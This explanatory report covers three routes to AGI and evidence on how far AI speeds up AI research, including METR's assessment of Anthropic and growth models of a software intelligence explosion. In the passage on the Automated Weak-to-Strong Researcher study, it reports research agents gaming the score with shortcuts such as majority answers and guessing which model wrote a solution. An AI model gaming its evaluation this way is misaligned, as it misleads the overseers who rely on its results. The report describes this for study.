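# Dividing research effort among routes to AGI: self-improving coding agents, world models and robotics

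## What are the three routes to AGI, and what does it mean to divide effort among them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, reading and learning new subjects. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller companies are trying to build it, but they disagree about how. A route is a line of research that its backers expect to lead to AGI. Most of the debate is about three routes: software agents that carry out AI research themselves, world models that learn how an environment responds to actions, and robots that learn by handling things.

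### Language models, reinforcement learning and coding agents

All three routes draw on the same few techniques. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next word in a text. During training, the model takes a passage such as "the glass fell off the table and" and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

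If the model gave the correct word a probability p, its error is measured as a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and 3 bits when p is one eighth. The training loss is the average penalty over a large body of text. A computer can calculate it without a human judge, so lowering the loss is a verifiable task, meaning one whose result a machine can check automatically and with little computation.

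Training by prediction produces a model that continues text the way people write it. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For a language model, the score may come from checking a mathematical answer or running a program against its tests. Developers usually train by prediction first, then add reinforcement learning.

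A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help. It can open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again.

### Agents that improve AI

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a small demonstration of the self-improvement route. The guide *karpathy/autoresearch* describes a coding agent that receives the script for training a small language model and may change almost anything in it, including the model's architecture and the amount of text it processes at a time. After each change, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks only one score, the model's average prediction loss in bits per byte on text set aside for testing. The agent keeps the change if the score falls and otherwise restores the old script. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

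The agent tunes a separate, much smaller model and does not become more capable itself, so this is still some way from an AI that improves itself. Recursive self-improvement requires developers to use such discoveries to build a better agent, which then does more of the research. A person also chose the question and the score. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into engineers' tasks, such as implementing experiments and fixing bugs, and scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results and deciding which ideas get computing power. Karpathy's loop covers much of the engineers' work but only a little of the scientists'.

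Backers of this route aim to cover both. Toner and colleagues report that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Backers often look beyond AGI to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field. Researchers can separately measure how much agents already speed up research.

### Models that predict the world

*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of world-model research, starts with the example of a glass knocked off a table. Asked what happens next, a chatbot may produce several hundred words on potential energy and stress waves, while a five-year-old says that the glass breaks. The chatbot can also predict that the glass will break, but it has learned about falling objects mostly from text, while the child has seen them fall.

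A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Suppose an elbow is moving toward a glass at the edge of a table. The model should predict that the glass will fall, and that moving it away from the edge first would keep it from breaking. A system that can make both predictions can choose between the actions before taking either. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds work this way, by trying out alternatives on a "small-scale model" of reality. The modern technical term came from reinforcement learning. According to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), Ha and Schmidhuber proposed in 2018 that an agent could learn a simulator of its environment and plan with it.

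Since then, people have used the term for at least three different things, and much of the confusion about this route comes from mixing them up.

Some companies use "world model" to mean a simulator that generates video or scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces an environment that a user can wander through for several minutes, and Marble, from the startup World Labs, turns a prompt into a three-dimensional scene. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) divides this group into renderers and strict simulators. A renderer outputs pixels that look right to a viewer, whereas a strict simulator outputs the state of the world, meaning shapes, positions and physical behavior that another program can compute with. For the falling glass, a renderer would give a convincing clip of it shattering, while a strict simulator would give its path and the force of the impact. The distinction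 matters for robotics because a rendered city can look flawless from above and still fail when someone tries to drive through it. World Labs also applies the term to planners, which output actions and are close to what roboticists build.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in December 2025 to found AMI Labs, instead uses "world model" to mean a predictor that works on compressed representations. Such a model reduces each video frame to a much shorter list of numbers, then predicts the list for a later moment without generating the frame itself. He argues that people do the same, since someone who imagines a glass hitting the floor doesn't work out where each splinter will land.

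*LaLa-World* (2026) adds a practical reason. A planning system has to compare many possible sequences of actions, and a video generator must produce the visual detail of every imagined future. Comparing 100 plans of ten steps each means generating 1,000 steps for one decision. Meta's V-JEPA 2, the fullest public demonstration of LeCun's approach that 蒋 describes, learned by predicting compressed representations of video regions that researchers had hidden. It remains uncertain whether such a representation keeps everything a planner will later need.

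The line between generators and compressed predictors is blurry. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing the video game *Minecraft*, then practiced inside its own model of the game until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. It learns to reconstruct pixels, but according to Danijar Hafner, who led the project, it predicts in an abstract space.

In the remaining sense, a world model is knowledge held inside a language model. If it exists, it forms as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have to look for it among the network's internal numbers. They have searched models that play the game Othello for a coherent picture of the board. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* takes a skeptical view of what they found, describing it as "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that do not add up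 to one consistent picture. Its best example is a model trained on taxi directions, which gave nearly perfect driving directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets and its performance collapsed. The result is a warning that correct answers need not come from a coherent map, but it does not settle what far larger models contain.

Someone who says AGI needs a world model may therefore be asking for a new research program, or for something that could emerge inside the systems labs already train. Quanta Magazine described Google DeepMind and OpenAI as betting that a world model will form by itself, given enough video, 3D simulation and other data beyond text. LeCun thinks it will take a new architecture, and the world model clearly needs its own research budget only if he is right.

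### Robots that learn by doing

Embodiment means learning and acting through a physical body, in practice a robot. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* motivates it by pointing out that sweeping a floor, unlike playing a whole game of Othello, can't be done with pen and paper.

Folding laundry has become a standard test for robots. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains why it is hard. A towel constantly changes shape, it has no single correct place to grasp, and a slight slip of a finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall.

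Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) describes how a robot can learn the task. People first demonstrate it by controlling the robot remotely, and the model learns to imitate them. A robot trained only by imitation tends to succeed just some of the time, because a small error puts the cloth in a position that the demonstrations never covered, where the next error is likelier and larger. (Even without that effect, a fold of 50 movements, each with an independent 99% chance of success and no chance of recovery, would succeed only about 60% of the time.) So an operator lets the robot work, takes over when it goes wrong and shows it how to recover. Then the robot practices on its own with reinforcement learning. A second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task, and training favors the actions that raise the estimate. The company's robot later folded 50 unfamiliar items of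 laundry in an unfamiliar home.

The American startup Sunday gathers its demonstrations without a robot. Volunteers do housework in sensor gloves that cost about $200 to make and closely match the hands of Memo, Sunday's household robot (IT之家, *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%*, 2026). Memo then practices by itself. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that in the fall of 2026 Memo worked in 20 homes it had never entered before. It folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions and needed no remote control for 99.8% of the working time. This is strong evidence that a robot can carry a skill into unfamiliar homes, but it covers only one chore, and the embodied route to AGI would need the same reliability across a great many.

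### AGI with and without a body

Whether AGI requires robots depends partly on how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find no agreed definition, and companies differ on whether physical work counts. Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear whether physical labor is included. Microsoft has described AGI as often meaning human performance at all tasks, which, read literally, includes physical tasks.

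In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give one of researchers' most precise cognitive definitions: an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. The test covers knowledge of how objects behave, such as what happens when a glass bottle drops onto concrete, but a system could score 100% without ever picking up an object.

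Critics find that definition too narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a similar definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is not really general because it seems to exclude physical tasks like locomotion. Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI framework (2023) takes a middle position. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality.

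*Physical AI* (2026) uses the term Physical AGI for the more demanding target, a system that combines broad understanding and learning with reliable action in the physical world, at a level comparable to capable humans. "AGI" on its own usually means cognitive AGI. The choice of definition can change a forecast date considerably, because only Physical AGI requires robotics.

### What there is to divide

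Research effort requires researchers, computing power and money, all of which are scarce. Few people have run large AI experiments, and someone who spends the year on robot hands can't spend it on coding agents. Even within one lab, the chips used to test new ideas (experiment compute) could instead train the next large model or serve paying customers. Money can buy more of both, but slowly, because experts take years to train and data centers take time to build. It also pays for things that matter more on some routes than on others, such as robots and the people who demonstrate chores to them.

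A research portfolio is the division of these inputs among the routes, and it can look different depending on which input one counts. A lab whose robotics researchers are held back mainly by collecting demonstrations might have a tenth of its researchers in robotics but give them a fiftieth of its computing power. Some work also serves more than one route. Physical Intelligence built its laundry-folding system on a model trained on language and images, so part of the work behind language models also contributed to robotics.

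A portfolio also means different things for a lab, an investor and a government. A lab's managers can choose how to divide its work. An investor's portfolio consists of stakes in companies, each of which may follow a single route. *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on the money moving toward world models; AMI Labs alone has raised more than $1 billion, according to 蒋. An investor with shares in AMI Labs, Sunday and a maker of coding agents would have a spread across routes that none of the three companies has. A government divides research grants, public computing centers and its own purchases among the routes.

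The field as a whole also has a portfolio, but nobody chooses it. Suppose three labs have 300 researchers each. The field has 300 people on each route whether each lab puts everyone on a different route or assigns 100 people to each, but every lab's exposure to failure differs between the two arrangements. Ownership can also change while the research continues. World Labs announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, according to its *Research & Insights* page.

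### The dispute

One side thinks most effort should go to coding agents, because agents that speed up AI research would also speed up any work still needed on world models and robots. The other side thinks general intelligence requires knowledge of the physical world that text and code leave out, so world models, robots or both need large investments of their own now.

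## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The case for concentrating on coding agents depends largely on how much they already help the people who build AI. The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it.

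### The self-improvement loop

Karpathy's demonstration covers the inner part of the loop, in which an agent changes how a small model trains, tests the change and keeps it only if the score improves.

A lab's engineers must also test the surviving changes on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. They use the changes that still work to train the next full model, which then becomes the agent that proposes the next round of changes.

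Researchers call a lasting gain of this kind a compute multiplier, a better method that reaches the same capability with a fraction of the computing power. A method that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2. If another method independently gives a multiplier of 1.5, the two together give 3.

A small experiment takes minutes or hours, while developing a new frontier model takes months. Agents can therefore speed up research a great deal while people still direct the longer cycle of developing new models. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

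### Why AI research suits agents

A computer can check prediction loss and running speed, so an agent can try thousands of ideas without a person grading them. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), compares this with mathematics, where a computer can also check a proof. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the fall of 2026, a model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours.

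The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is automating proof but shows little sign of producing powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want proofs mainly for the understanding they bring, whereas a lab can use a training recipe that works even if nobody can explain it. He also thinks many advances come from connecting existing ideas. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, could carry information across long passages. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

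The comparison with mathematics has limits. A correct proof is conclusive, but a lower loss on a small model is only evidence about what will happen on a large one. Checking a proof also takes very little compute, while testing a training idea at full scale can take a large share of a lab's chips. A person also still has to choose a metric that captures what the lab wants.

### Experiments in which agents run the loop

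Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

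That is a very large improvement in eleven months. But the human figure covers less than a day's work, so it doesn't show how far an expert could get in a week. Code for training frontier models probably has less room for improvement, since engineers have already spent years tuning it.

In a harder experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, both small enough for a training run to finish in under two hours.

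The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels. Bringing the strong model to 64.6% recovers 0.23 of the gap, and bringing it to 79.4% recovers 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in separate sandboxes, where they could share findings and code but could not see the correct labels. They reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time that cost about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and analyzed the results themselves.

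Still, people chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different starting direction. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and finished with a lower score. The human baseline wasn't quite a fair comparison either, because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

Wen and colleagues also caught the agents gaming the score, although the researchers had tried to remove such shortcuts beforehand. On math problems, the most frequent answer was often correct, and the agents used this pattern to skip the weak model altogether. On coding problems, they identified which language model had written each solution and used that to guess whether it was right.

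The methods had mixed success in other settings. The best one also worked on math and coding problems, while another worked on math but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method badly. Even so, the agents' success on small models has not yet made training a large one more compute-efficient.

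These experiments mostly leave out the choice of what to try next, which a scientist makes many times a day. Anthropic tested this on 129 real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people chose poorly, the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers, but the rise over time is still informative.

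OpenAI's own tests show similarly uneven ability. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They managed 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

### How much the labs use their own agents

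Usage figures have risen even faster than test scores. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more lines of code do not necessarily mean better software.

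In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records and messages, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy, with no person involved). By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. One weakness is that Claude was judging its own contribution, although Anthropic used a separate copy to do the rating.

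Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of agent users increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August, according to Patel, who cites the company's September account. That is 2.8 doublings in roughly three months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Emberson values the usage at the prices outside customers pay. By November, top researchers' use had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

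Spending doesn't measure research progress, however, because an agent can use a lot of computing power on an idea that fails. The same problem affects another OpenAI figure, 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long agents run, so eight hours of fruitless work count as a full day. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage metrics because research has many other bottlenecks.

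Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and another to run. If agents make the programming eight times faster, the total falls from 2 days to 1.125, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming could only double the pace, because each experiment would still take a day to run. To go faster than that, researchers would have to run more experiments at once or choose better ones.

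Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March 2026 on AI's overall effect on their output. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a strict reading of the claim would mean that AI was as useful as making each employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Its author considered that very unlikely.

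Other estimates are lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI tools had made their work about three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, partly because people use fast tools on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

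### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which these figures show only indirectly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

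The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to put models and benchmarks on one scale. In the usual form of the method, a model of ability C has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to get half the points. Fitting all the scores together lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

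METR then compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

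The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. The data may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the team concluded from all the evidence, including the parts they could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, and Anthropic's models have little room left to improve on many of the benchmarks. More broadly, METR's update later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that those capabilities are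 also "getting harder to measure".

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Brinsa reports that another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff saw early signs of such contributions.

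Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

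Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. One of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold if AI is the likely cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

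### Other explanations for the acceleration

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration, with the best score on the public index rising about 90% faster from April 2024. Coding agents were still too weak to explain it. Around that time, developers began training reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

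The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the same thing may have happened at Anthropic a year later. The acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. If Anthropic was late to large-scale reasoning training, that would explain its acceleration without any contribution from coding agents.

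This is a strong objection, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about why Anthropic has kept up the faster pace, and Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, along with other material. A further acceleration at OpenAI, which adopted reasoning training early, would be harder to reconcile with nostalgebraist's explanation.

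Unreleased models provide some evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a one-time leap at Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that explanation much less convincing and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There may also have been both a jump and a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the points well. With so few models on the chart, choosing between these descriptions is still partly a matter of judgment.

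### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because they are only one of the inputs to progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Cotra first separates better methods from bigger training runs. Capability, measured as effective compute, equals the computing power used in training times the compute multipliers from better methods. Suppose both factors tripled every year before the acceleration, so effective compute grew 9-fold a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold a year. If training compute still only triples, compute multipliers must grow 27-fold, which is three years of their old growth in one, so methods would have to improve 3 times as fast. If training compute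 had contributed only half as much to growth as methods did (on a logarithmic scale), methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The calculation assumes that training compute has kept growing at the same rate, which agrees with METR's finding. It also assumes that a steady rise in the index corresponds to steady exponential growth in effective compute.

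The second step converts faster discovery of methods into an equivalent increase in labor. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes that the pace of discovery equals the square root of labor times the square root of experiment compute. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, with equal weight on each. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the pace of discovery takes 4 times the labor and tripling it takes 9 times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

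The same two steps apply to METR's other estimates. The ranges below assume that training compute had contributed between 50% and 100% as much as methods.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of compute multipliers | Research labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
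| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

Squaring magnifies the uncertainty, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's analyses becomes a range from almost no gain to a more than twentyfold one. The result also depends on how much of the speedup came from AI. If the pace would have been 1.2 without AI, as the 80% figure suggests, AI needs to have multiplied labor by only about 4 to raise the pace to 2.

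The equal weighting is also a guess. If labor had a weight of two thirds and experiments one third, doubling overall progress would take 4 to 5 times as much labor. If the weights were reversed, it would take 16 to 27 times as much.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, labs kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips as the easy improvements ran out. When progress is faster, the easy improvements run out sooner, but hiring doesn't speed up to match, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the speed-up from AI may now be about tenfold, though she calls the estimate very uncertain. Whether such a speed-up can keep compounding is a separate question.

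Ten times the labor here means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, not that there are ten times as many researchers. A larger staff would get less done per person because people duplicate work and have to coordinate.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which Cotra points out is close to her own figure. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because staff voted with emoji reactions and may have been thinking only of the tasks they hand to an agent, while Cotra's figure has to cover the whole working day. Brinsa reports that METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence.

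## Can faster AI research sustain itself without new data, hardware or ideas?

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up describes how much AI may help researchers now. But a software intelligence explosion would require each improvement in AI software to speed up research enough that the next one arrives sooner, many times in a row, on the same chips. If that is possible, a lab could concentrate on coding agents and let them make the other advances it needs. Otherwise, the agents would speed up ordinary research, which would still depend on new chips, data and human ideas.

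### A model of the loop

The standard growth model tracks software efficiency, S, meaning how much capability a lab gets from a fixed amount of computing power. S grows at the rate

g = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

where R is the research input and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures the returns to more research. With λ = 0.6, doubling the research makes progress 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as fast, less than double because of duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of S cuts the pace to 2^(−0.4) = 0.76 of its previous level.

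Once AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much AI research. Each doubling of S multiplies the pace by 1.52 × 0.76 = 1.15, so each doubling takes less time than the last. More generally, g is proportional to S^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio λ/β, usually written r, exceeds 1.

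That version leaves out the computing power for experiments. If labor and experiment compute have equal weights, as in Cotra's square-root formula, and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling S multiplies research input by only 1.41. The pace then changes by a factor of 1.41^0.6 × 0.76 = 0.93, so the same λ and β now give a loop that slows down. With these weights, the loop speeds up only if λ/2 exceeds β, which means r must exceed 2. In general, r must exceed one divided by labor's weight, which is 1.5 for a weight of two thirds and 3 for a weight of one third.

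The table gives the time needed for ten doublings of S, roughly a thousandfold gain, if β is 0.4 and the first doubling after full automation takes two months. At one doubling every six months, the same gain would take 60 months.

| λ | r | Months for ten doublings, labor only | Months for ten doublings, fixed compute with half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 27.9 | 49.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 11.6 | 27.9 |
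| 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 14.9 |

Every entry is below 60, so the initial jump in speed can still compress years of progress even if the loop misses the threshold. The speedup then fades, and in the slowest case the tenth doubling takes about nine and a half months.

### How large is r?

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, r, from history. If software efficiency has grown steadily, the increase in research must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

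In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organization Forethought estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months. It concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, which would put r above 1. With two efficiency doublings a year, r exceeds 2 only if the number of researchers has doubled less than once a year.

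Forethought's six-month figure is a compromise between two measurements. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, argues that such rates are not interchangeable and attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

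The uncertainty about how quickly efficiency doubles is wide enough to change the answer. If the number of researchers had doubled every year, r would be 0.86 if efficiency doubled every 14 months and 2.4 if it doubled every five.

Counting experiment compute as an input changes both the estimate of r and the threshold. Suppose the number of researchers doubled once a year, while experiment compute and software efficiency each doubled twice. If labor is the only input, r is 2, which is above the threshold of 1 and supports an explosion. If labor and compute are weighted equally, research input doubled 1.5 times a year, so r is 1.33. The threshold is then 2, which rules out an explosion.

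In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought used its guesses about such quantities to estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought says its simulation holds experiment compute constant, so any growth in chips would raise these odds. A LessWrong commenter objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess, and that the formal presentation could make readers forget this. The objection seems right. The model is useful for showing which quantities matter, but no one has measured them well enough to say which side of the threshold AI research is on.

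### The limit from computing power

If labor and compute have equal weights, labor can still substitute for compute, but inefficiently, since a millionfold increase in labor raises research input only a thousandfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a stricter formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, in which the gains from extra labor approach a limit. With compute fixed at 1 and one illustrative choice of parameters, the pace of progress is (½L^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5), where L is labor. As L grows, its term shrinks toward zero and the pace approaches 2^5, or 32 times the starting level. A thousand times the labor gives a pace of about 10, and a million times gives about 24.

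A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the essay thinks this formula fits history badly. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, experiment compute grew about a hundred-million-fold, while labor on frontier research grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. Someone who calibrated the formula in a world with vastly slower chips could have concluded that today's chips would make progress only about four times faster. This is a good reason not to estimate the ceiling from a single date, but it doesn't show that labor can replace compute, because compute grew more than labor did.

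A lab that never gets more training compute also can't benefit fully from scale-dependent innovations, which help big models much more than small ones. The forum comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* quotes a study that measured a 6,930-fold efficiency gain over 11 years and attributed a factor of 2,700 to scale-dependent changes. On a logarithmic scale, that is 89% of the total.

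Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if software progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, the true r is half the historical estimate. An r of 1.8 would fall to 0.9, below even the easier threshold, which Forethought says could very plausibly block an explosion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points to evidence in the other direction, since some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low.

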